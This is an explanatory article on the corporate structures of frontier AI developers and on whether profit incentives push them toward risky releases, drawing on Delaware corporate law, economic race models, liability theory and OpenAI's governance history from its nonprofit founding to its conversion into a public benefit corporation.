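# Corporate structure of AI developers and whether financial incentives drive risk-taking

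## How AI developers are owned, and the argument that profit makes them reckless

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Investors fund much of their work, directly or through a parent company, and gain when the company's value rises. Critics argue that this pushes developers to take risks that society as a whole would refuse. Some call for structural separation, a rule or agreement that stops one company from both building dangerous systems and selling products and shares. Sceptics answer that rivalry between companies, and between governments, would produce much the same behaviour whoever owned the developers.

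### Why developers need outside money

Training an advanced model and running it for customers takes specialised chips, data centres and electricity, which the industry calls "compute". The cost of compute can easily exceed revenue. OpenAI is on track to pay out $45 billion more in cash than it takes in during 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects revenue of about $35 billion for the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026).

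OpenAI began as a nonprofit and hoped that donations would cover its costs. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) recount in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that donations fell short. Loans help only up to a point, because the company must repay them even if its next model doesn't sell. Selling shares raises money that it never has to repay.

The need is easy to overstate, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes prospectus figures showing that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In the first half of the year, it took in $16.3 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It still raised more than $107 billion in November through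 private placements and an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. The sale valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

Anthropic's purchase commitments explain more of this than its past spending. It owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal count that thezvi reproduces, and it cannot cancel most of them. Such contracts raise the delay cost, which is what a company loses by postponing the training or release of a model, because the payments are due whether or not it has a new model to sell. The company would owe these payments under any legal form.

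### What shareholders own and what directors owe them

Investors receive equity, a share of ownership, in return for their money. Employees, suppliers and lenders get the sums in their contracts, and shareholders own what is left. In an ordinary company, shareholders have an uncapped claim, which means there is no limit on how much profit they can receive. Shares usually also carry votes in the election of directors, but a company can separate voting rights from rights to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, describes some classes of share that have votes but no claim on profits, and another that has a claim on profits but almost no votes.

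Limited liability caps shareholders' losses but not their gains. Someone who pays $10,000 for shares can lose no more than that, whatever harm the company does. If a company worth $100 billion caused $300 billion of damage, its owners would lose at most $100 billion, and the victims would have to seek the rest from insurers or the government. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its insurance may be inadequate, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

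A company can cause a lot of external harm, which is damage that falls on people other than the company and its owners and that the company does not pay for. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the Delaware judge Laster (2024) describes a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costlier, cleaner one. If no law makes the factory pay for its pollution, the owners keep all of the extra profit from the dirty process and bear only a small part of the pollution, which the whole neighbourhood shares. Economists use the term risk shifting for a related behaviour, in which a company chooses a riskier course because its owners keep the gains while creditors or the public bear part of the losses. A global catastrophe would hurt shareholders too, but they would bear only a small part of the harm and would keep all of the profit until it happened.

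Company law does little to correct this. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors owe a duty of loyalty to the company and its shareholders and a duty of care in making decisions. In her speech *Back to Basics*, Will (2026), another judge of the state's Court of Chancery, says that employees, customers and the environment "can be a means, but not an end". In her account, directors create value for shareholders within the limits set by other laws, such as those on labour and the environment.

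In the *McRitchie* case, a shareholder of Meta, the owner of Facebook, argued that because most investors hold diversified portfolios, directors who serve their shareholders must avoid harming the wider economy. Laster dismissed the suit in April 2024, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, although a company may write different duties into its charter. Scholars still disagree about whether maximising shareholder wealth is mandatory or a default that companies can change, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware Chancery Weighs In on Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2024) sets out.

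None of this requires a board to be reckless. Under the business judgment rule, courts consider whether directors were honest, free of conflicts and well informed, not whether they chose correctly. The rule protects both a board that holds back a model because a disaster would ruin the company and a board that risks the company on a bold release. Directors of an ordinary company would run into legal trouble only if they openly sacrificed shareholder value to benefit outsiders, and few boards would ever need to justify a decision that way.

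Pay probably matters as much as legal duty. According to Laster's summary of the facts, Meta requires directors who work for the company to own at least $4 million of its shares, and outside directors at least $750,000. Directors with that much stock have a personal reason to care about the share price, even without a legal duty.

### Four legal forms

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but must use it for its purpose. An ordinary company is run for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit can also control a for-profit company, which lets the company sell shares while the nonprofit keeps the power to choose the company's directors.

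| Legal form | Who elects the board | Who receives the profits | Who can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | Usually the existing board, which picks its own successors | Nobody; surpluses go back into the mission | Mainly the state attorney general |
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | Shareholders | Nobody, unless the charter sets a mission; shareholders can sue over duties owed to them |
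| PBC | Shareholders, unless the charter gives others seats to fill | Shareholders | Shareholders above a minimum holding |
| Company controlled by a nonprofit | The nonprofit | Investors, sometimes up to a cap, and the nonprofit on any stake it holds | The attorney general, over the nonprofit's mission; also larger shareholders if the company is a PBC |

AI developers mix these forms. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists Google DeepMind and Meta as ordinary for-profit companies. OpenAI is now a PBC controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic is a PBC in which a trust without a financial stake elects part of the board. xAI registered in Nevada as a benefit corporation, which is similar to a PBC, and dropped that status in May 2024.

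### What Delaware asks of a public benefit corporation

Delaware first allowed PBCs in 2013, and nearly two dozen now trade on stock markets or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. The subchapter doesn't specify how much weight each should get. At least every two years, the company must give shareholders a statement of how well it has promoted its public benefit, but it has to publish that statement only if its charter or bylaws require it.

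Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the mission against profit, and only if the plaintiffs together hold at least 2% of the company's shares. Members of the public who would benefit from the mission or be harmed by its neglect cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In a private company worth $1.5 trillion, plaintiffs would need $30 billion of stock, while the $2 million threshold would require only about 24,000 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share.

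Shareholders who meet that requirement face a second obstacle, because the Delaware Code treats a director as having met the balancing duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director an interested party.

The Court of Chancery first applied this safe harbour to a sale of control on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, saying that the directors should have looked harder for a better deal. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best price they reasonably can when selling control. The court held that a PBC's directors have no such obligation (Greco and Guarnera,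 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*), and it dismissed the case under the safe harbour.

This protects a cautious AI developer, because its board can turn down money for the sake of the mission and expect to win in court. But the same safe harbour covers a board that always puts profit first, provided its members inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that a benefit corporation can treat the public interest as a pretext and that the legal form will do little to stop it. Will, who defends the ordinary rule, has a similar worry that a board that can justify anything by pointing to competing interests "becomes accountable to no one". PBC status allows restraint but doesn't require it, so whether it changes behaviour depends on who picks the directors and what those directors want.

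### The argument, link by link

Criticism of profit-seeking AI developers has grown along with investment in AI. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She writes that developers will have to outpace competitors to earn a profit on that investment. A company that hopes to be worth trillions has to keep offering better models to justify its valuation. According to CBS News, the value of these businesses depends on spreading a technology that its own makers think could cause worldwide harm.

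Put in order, the argument has four links, and each can fail separately.

1. A company's structure shapes its financial incentives. Uncapped shares, votes for shareholders and pay in stock all reward a rising valuation. The link weakens if every form of company faces the same bills, because a developer under nonprofit control must also please whoever pays for its compute. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft promptly hired him, and he was back in charge of OpenAI within a week.

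2. Financial incentives shape decisions about safety. They need not. The business judgment rule leaves boards room to be careful, and some managers will forgo revenue out of conviction. People also run risks for reasons that have little to do with money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein borrow the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's phrase "technical sweetness" for the pull that work at the cutting edge has on engineers, including those who worry about the dangers. The telling evidence is a decision in which money pointed one way and caution the other.

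3. Those decisions raise the chance of serious harm. An early release is not always a dangerous one, and if a rival would have launched an equally capable model a few weeks later, waiting might have changed very little. Companies also have selfish reasons to be safe. Mills notes that some people expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to keep developers in line. That threat should work best for harms that victims can trace and companies can afford, and worst for the catastrophes that trouble the critics most.

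4. A different structure would lower that chance. It is possible to accept everything up to this point and still doubt the remedy. A careful developer achieves little if a careless one overtakes it, and for-profit rivals can often outbid it for capital and engineers. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that an admirable structure could lull regulators into doing less. They also find some encouragement in companies that charitable foundations own, a common arrangement in Denmark: most studies find that these perform about as well financially as ordinary companies, often while taking somewhat less risk.

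The reformers' argument requires all four links to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance.

### One pressure among several, or the decisive one

People in this debate often combine a modest claim with a much stronger one. The modest claim is that profit adds to the pressure to take risks. Hardly anyone denies it, and OpenAI and Anthropic conceded it when they chose unusual structures because they feared what an exclusive focus on profit would do. The stronger claim is that profit is the deciding factor, so the same people with the same technology would act quite differently if nobody stood to get rich. Critics who told Mills that trillions of dollars in incentives will always loom larger than safety come close to saying this. But state laboratories, which have no shareholders, might also take such risks. Mills's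 article also describes a race between countries, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein fear that governments in an arms race could become the most dangerous actors of all.

A handful of cases in which money tipped a decision would support the modest claim. The bold claim requires evidence that developers facing similar competition take clearly fewer risks when their investors have weak claims on profit than when they have strong ones. The modest claim alone might justify an inexpensive reform. Structural separation would be expensive because it would cut a laboratory off from the sales and share issues that now pay for its compute, so its supporters need to show that profit accounts for a large part of the danger.

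Financial pressure can also influence a developer whose leaders have no interest in getting rich. Suppose the founders want to stay at the frontier only because they trust themselves more than their rivals. They must still raise capital to buy compute, and to do that they must show investors a new model every few months. From outside, their company would be hard to distinguish from one that seeks profit for its own sake, but the two would respond to different measures. A cap on investors' returns might make the profit-seeking company more cautious, but the founders who don't seek profit would still need as much capital and would have fewer willing investors. A rule that slowed every developer at once would help those founders more, because keeping up with their rivals would then cost less.

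## One release decision in numbers: what the incentive argument assumes

An imaginary company worth $1 trillion has built a new model and can either release it now or hold it back for more safety work. Waiting would cost the company $20 billion, or 2% of its value, mostly because customers would go to rivals. Waiting would also cut the model's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. The catastrophe would do $50 trillion of harm to the public and destroy the company. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones for any real model.

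Delaying the release would cut the chance of a $50 trillion loss by half a percentage point, which is worth $250 billion to the public on average. It is worth only $5 billion to the owners, because they can lose no more than the company. Waiting would cost them $20 billion, so they release, even if they fully understand the danger. They come out $15 billion ahead because nearly all of the expected harm falls on other people.

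The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting for a useful product. If that loss came to more than about $235 billion, an early release would be better for society too. On the other hand, part of the owners' $20 billion isn't lost to society, because rivals would pick up the sales.

### Which assumptions matter

The company's size doesn't affect this decision. If the company were worth $2 trillion, waiting would cost $40 billion and reduce the expected loss by $10 billion, so the owners would still release. They wait only if the cut in risk, in percentage points, is larger than the percentage of the company's value that waiting costs. Here, waiting cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points and costs 2% of the company's value.

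The same thing happens in the more elaborate model in *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). Their firms weigh the percentage growth in profits from further development against the rate at which disaster arrives, so multiplying every profit by ten would not change their decision. If the percentages were the same, the owners of a company worth $1 billion would make the same choice as owners with trillions of dollars at stake, the figure critics often point to.

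| Assumption | In the example | When the owners would wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting | 2% of the company's value | Below 0.5% |
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.5 percentage points | Above 2 percentage points |
| Owners' total loss in a catastrophe | $1 trillion | Above $4 trillion |
| Company's value, if the cost of waiting stays at 2% | $1 trillion | Never |
| Harm to the public | $50 trillion | Never, unless the owners pay for some of it |

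These owners would not delay the release even if safety work removed all the risk. The risk is only 1%, so removing it would be worth $10 billion to them, half of what waiting costs. They leave harm to the public out of this calculation, but that harm determines whether their interests conflict with society's. If the catastrophe would do less than $3 trillion of harm to outsiders, an early release would be better for society too, even before counting customers' gains.

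The owners would accept a cheaper delay, costing $4 billion, without any outside pressure, because it would protect $5 billion of their own money. In an opinion article about AI companies' stock market listings, Khomyn argues that each laboratory bears only a fraction of the cost of getting safety wrong, and that without government standards its spending on safety will bring negative returns. The example supports the first claim, but the second is too broad, because some safety work saves a laboratory more than it costs.

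A catastrophe that killed the shareholders would also change the calculation, and the size of each person's holding would then matter. For someone with $1 million of shares, waiting has a net cost of $15,000 and lowers the chance of dying by half a percentage point. They should want to wait if they value their own survival at more than $3 million. A founder with $10 billion of shares should want to wait only if they value it at more than $30 billion. Very large personal stakes could therefore make people more willing to take risks, even though the company's total value does not affect the result.

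### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

The owners would reverse their decision if they stood to lose more than $4 trillion. They would already lose the company, worth $1 trillion, so they would have to pay more than $3 trillion in damages, which is only 6% of the harm to the public. But the company would have nothing left to pay with, and limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth.

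Lawyers and economists call a company in this position judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay in full what a court might order. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because they lose everything either way. Shavell's business example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The company may build the plant even if society would be better off without it, and may then spend too little on running it safely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence of this effect in studies of environmental liability.

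In Shavell's model, richer injurers take more care, at least when they must pay for any harm they cause. The finding that a company's size makes no difference comes from a model with a different assumption about what care costs. Shavell assumes that a given precaution costs the same however rich the injurer is. Suppose a testing programme costs $2 billion at any company and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That cut is worth $1 billion to the owners of a $1 trillion company, who would skip the programme, and $3 billion to the owners of a $3 trillion company, who would pay for it. The cost of a delay, however, tends to grow with the company, because a delay holds up the whole business. Higher valuations may therefore lead companies to test more but not to accept longer delays.

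The incentive to take care also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets the stronger incentive, because proper care lets it escape liability altogether. Suppose lawsuits, rather than the catastrophe itself, would ruin the invented company, and a court would accept the delay as proper care. Waiting would then remove the whole 1% chance of losing $1 trillion. That is worth $10 billion to the owners, twice their incentive under strict liability but still too little to make them wait.

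Shareholders in an AI developer often have other investments, which a global catastrophe would also damage. Khomyn points out that most investors now hold some AI risk through index funds and pensions. If the hypothetical company's shareholders stood to lose another $3 trillion on their other investments, they would be better off if it waited. Under the *McRitchie* ruling, though, directors have no duty to take those losses into account.

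### When the owners have little left to lose

Debt gives owners another reason to gamble. Suppose a company has fixed obligations of $1,000 billion and must choose between a safe plan worth $900 billion and a gamble. The gamble is equally likely to leave the company worth $1,400 billion or $200 billion. Creditors are paid first, and the owners keep whatever is left.

| Outcome | Company's value | Creditors receive | Owners receive |
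|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | $900 billion | $900 billion | Nothing |
| Gamble succeeds | $1,400 billion | $1,000 billion | $400 billion |
| Gamble fails | $200 billion | $200 billion | Nothing |
| Gamble, on average | $800 billion | $600 billion | $200 billion |

The gamble destroys $100 billion of value on average, but the owners prefer it because the safe plan gives them nothing. Their gain comes from the creditors, who are $300 billion worse off.

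*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is a well-known account of this kind of risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling wrote that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to gamble with the lenders' money. In their example, an owner borrows after promising a low-risk project, then switches to a more volatile one. The owner's shares work like an option to buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, and an option becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread further apart. The owner can therefore gain from the switch even if it lowers the total value of the company.

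But lenders who expect the switch can protect themselves by paying less for the debt or by writing covenants into the loan that restrict what the owner may do. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the owner then bears the cost, and so has a reason to offer lenders credible assurances. The public has no such contract with an AI developer. People who would suffer in a catastrophe cannot charge the company more for building a riskier model, and they need legislation to forbid it.

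This motive is probably weak at the leading developers today because their shareholders have so much to lose. Anthropic's valuation at its IPO was more than three times its cloud commitments, so its owners are far from the position in the table. The motive would grow stronger if a developer's valuation collapsed while its commitments stayed the same.

### What rivals add

The company in the first example loses money by waiting mainly because it has competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors affect each other's precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI then works with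 probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), capped at 1, so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en),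 or zero once μ reaches en.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
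| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the table, more enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely. Adding teams does too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

The harmful effect of information is harder to apply to real companies. Teams in this model choose their safety level once, so learning about rivals mainly tells them how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in their model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. AI developers also make decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better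 guide to the effects of openness about internal AI models.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also shows that firms can hold back even if they care about disaster only because it would end their profits. They race when the risk is low, but when it is high, each wants to hold back as long as the other does. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Self-interest therefore protects the public best against dangers large enough to frighten the owners, and does little about a risk like the 1% in the invented case, which the company can tolerate but the public would want to reduce.

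*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In the main scenario, three laboratories racing each other pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%. The rule ignores losses to the public, so purely selfish laboratories would accept it if it bound all of them.

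Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the contest for commercial leadership, and the rest to each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. The contest's share falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25%. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, because Gan assumes how fast the laboratories race and then sets the contest's strength to produce that speed. The comparison is still useful because the laboratories are equally selfish in both situations but behave very differently.

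The invented company would also change its decision if a common rule made all of its rivals wait. It would lose few customers, and the main cost would be receiving its profits later, which Gan puts at 0.25% of value a month. If one month was long enough for the safety work, waiting would cost the owners $2.5 billion and bring them a benefit worth $5 billion, so they would agree to it.

### A nonprofit that wants to be first

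The scores in the race model measure how much a team wants each outcome, whether or not its reason is money. A nonprofit with no shareholders can still have high enmity if it distrusts its rivals, and losing the lead is then a disadvantage of delay.

Suppose a nonprofit laboratory cares only about preventing a catastrophe. It has the same model as the invented company, with a 1% risk if it releases now and a 0.5% risk if it waits. Releasing now makes it certain to be first, while waiting gives a rival a 20% chance of releasing first. The nonprofit believes the rival's model would carry a 5% risk. The overall risk of waiting is therefore 80% of 0.5% plus 20% of 5%, or 1.4%. This is higher than the 1% risk of releasing now, so the nonprofit releases now.

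The nonprofit's decision depends on how risky it believes its rivals' models are. If it put that risk below 3%, it would wait. Several laboratories could each believe that the others were careless, and then all of them would hurry. Banning shareholders would not correct that belief. But a nonprofit that came to trust its rivals would wait, while the invented company would still lose $20 billion by waiting.

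Some experimental evidence suggests that the race itself affects how people treat safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants had no investors pressing them to catch up, but speed did bring them private rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave with nothing to gain.

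### Whether reputation, customers and regulators make unsafe conduct costly

Defenders of private development reply that unsafe products are bad for business. The invented case leaves this out, because the company's model either causes a catastrophe or does no harm. Real models also fail in smaller ways, such as leaking data or deleting a customer's files. Those failures can bring lawsuits and cancelled contracts, and the company survives to bear the losses. Suppose waiting also cut the chance of a serious but survivable failure by 10 percentage points. If that failure would cost more than $150 billion, or 15% of the company's value, the owners would choose to wait.

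This reply is convincing when the people harmed are customers, or when customers can see the harm and care enough to leave. It also requires that the same safety work prevents both the small failures and the catastrophe. Work that stops a model from deleting files may not stop it from helping someone build a weapon. Some customers would also prefer a model with fewer safeguards.

Harm to outsiders seems to damage a company's reputation much less than harm to its customers or business partners. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. But the losses were about the same size as the legal penalties, which suggests that customers and business partners added little punishment of their own. Most victims of pollution don't buy the polluter's products,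 and most victims of an AI catastrophe might likewise not be the developer's customers. If the catastrophe destroyed the company, it would also have no reputation left to protect.

Regulators can punish an unsafe release before it harms anyone, while the company can still pay. In the invented case, a fine of more than $15 billion for skipping the safety work would make the owners wait if they were certain to be fined. If the regulator caught only half of violations, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion. Shavell adds that managers may fear prison even when the company's assets are too small for fines or damages to deter it. But regulators have to know what precautions to require, which is difficult with a new technology. A company that follows every rule may also take on too much dangerous work, because the rules don't make it pay for the risk that remains.

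## OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity, became a company that capped its investors' returns, and now has ordinary shares. Its leaders said each change was needed to raise more capital. A nonprofit has formally controlled the business throughout, so OpenAI's history gives some idea of how much such control can achieve when a developer depends on investors.

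### A charity with no shareholders

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest that someone other than Google should develop advanced AI first. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world, with "startup-like compensation" for its staff if the project worked. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), which opposed OpenAI's later restructuring, reproduces the email.

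The founders announced OpenAI that December, describing its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and therefore free to focus on benefiting people (OpenAI, 2015). Musk, Altman, Amazon's cloud business and other backers pledged $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit raised a total of $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. It also received computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses. By 2019, its leaders thought they would need around $10 billion, more than 70 times the cash they had raised, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

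The founders also disagreed about who should control OpenAI. In early 2018, Musk proposed taking control himself, either by holding a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever refused, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Musk left the board that February.

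### Returns with a ceiling

In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). The first round raised more than $100 million, so those investors could together receive more than $10 billion before reaching the cap.

OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor and expected the multiples to fall. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, but not in the round with the 100-times cap, as Fortune (2019) reported.

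Several other rules protected the mission. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, even if it cost them their whole stake. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, committed it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In May 2023, Altman told the US Congress that this unusual structure kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission.

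The structure didn't free OpenAI from commercial pressure, however. When OpenAI announced the subsidiary, it said that it would concentrate on technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. By 2020, although the nonprofit was still in control and the caps were still in force, OpenAI had to show investors that its technology could bring in revenue before then, so it built its first product. OpenAI says that selling a product also taught it how much safety in the real world differs from what it had expected in the laboratory, so the change may have benefited safety somewhat.

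### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said in a public statement that he had not been consistently candid with the board and that they had lost confidence in him. The statement did not mention a dangerous model or a dispute about money.

Testimony in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI gives a fuller account. In an October 2025 deposition, Sutskever, one of the four directors, said he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent members in which he accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, described a "culture of lying" and testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model, according to SarkariForms. Former directors also said they had raised concerns about safety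 processes as the for-profit business grew, Courthouse News reported. One of them, Helen Toner, called the original mission "deeply related" to safety.

In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

These accounts are more compatible than they look. A board cannot oversee the safety of a launch if it cannot rely on what its chief executive says about it, even if the product turns out to be harmless. But the evidence does not show that the directors were trying to stop a particular dangerous project, or that the people who wanted Altman back were choosing profit over caution.

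The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they depended on employees who could leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many held stakes in the company, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their holdings at a valuation of about $86 billion. They also had other reasons to sign, since many were loyal to Altman and the board had given them little explanation. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter too.

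Microsoft made the threat credible because it supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to its existing technology and offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites a Reuters report that investors considered suing the board. The investors would probably have had a weak case, because they had agreed in writing that the mission came before their returns, but they could still refuse to put in more money.

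One witness in Musk's case said she had understood at the time that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. He returned within days, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. No court had overruled the directors and no investor had outvoted them, but they gave way because they might otherwise have been left in control of a company with hardly any staff.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

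Investors then asked OpenAI to simplify its capital structure. In a court filing that the open letter quotes, OpenAI said that investors in its recent funding rounds had insisted on protection in case it failed to do so. In that case, some could withdraw from funding commitments, and others could reclaim their money with interest.

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the whole business, while the nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI complained that under the existing structure its board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The plan's critics saw this restriction as the main purpose of the structure.

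In April 2025, critics published an open letter to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. The signers included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but argued that OpenAI had legally committed itself to a higher standard.

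OpenAI's articles of incorporation give its purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The signers pointed out that building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. They argued that control of a leading developer serves the purpose better than any amount of money could. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

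They were also concerned about who could enforce the mission. The nonprofit's directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could sue them for neglecting it. Under the plan, only the PBC's shareholders could sue over the mission, and they have strong financial reasons to want the company to give profit more weight.

The signers expected OpenAI to reply that it needed to keep up with its competitors. They argued that keeping up would help humanity only if OpenAI was likely to handle AGI better than those competitors. They doubted that it was, citing press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and had failed to deliver the 20% of its computing power that it had promised to a team working on AGI safety.

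This list also weakens the signers' case, because the nonprofit had full control when these things happened. They answered in a footnote that a broken commitment should be enforced, not removed. Enforcement depends on officials who are willing and able to act. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, doubts that state attorneys general have the resources or the political will, and proposes a federal charter for AI laboratories instead.

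### Whether a charity could raise enough

OpenAI's main defence was that donations could never pay for its mission. In a May 2025 letter to employees (OpenAI, 2025), Altman wrote that making its services widely available would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. He testified in 2026 that only a for-profit structure could raise enough, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI also argued that it was losing ground in recruitment because all its significant competitors could offer staff conventional shares.

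The figures support OpenAI's central point that donations could not fund its work. OpenAI is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026. The $137 million it collected in cash donations would cover little more than one day of that, and no donor has offered anything close to the full amount.

But this shows only that a frontier developer needs investors, and OpenAI was also proposing to end the nonprofit's control. The signers treated that control and the profit caps as separate matters. Even if investors disliked the caps, OpenAI had not explained why removing them required the nonprofit to give up control.

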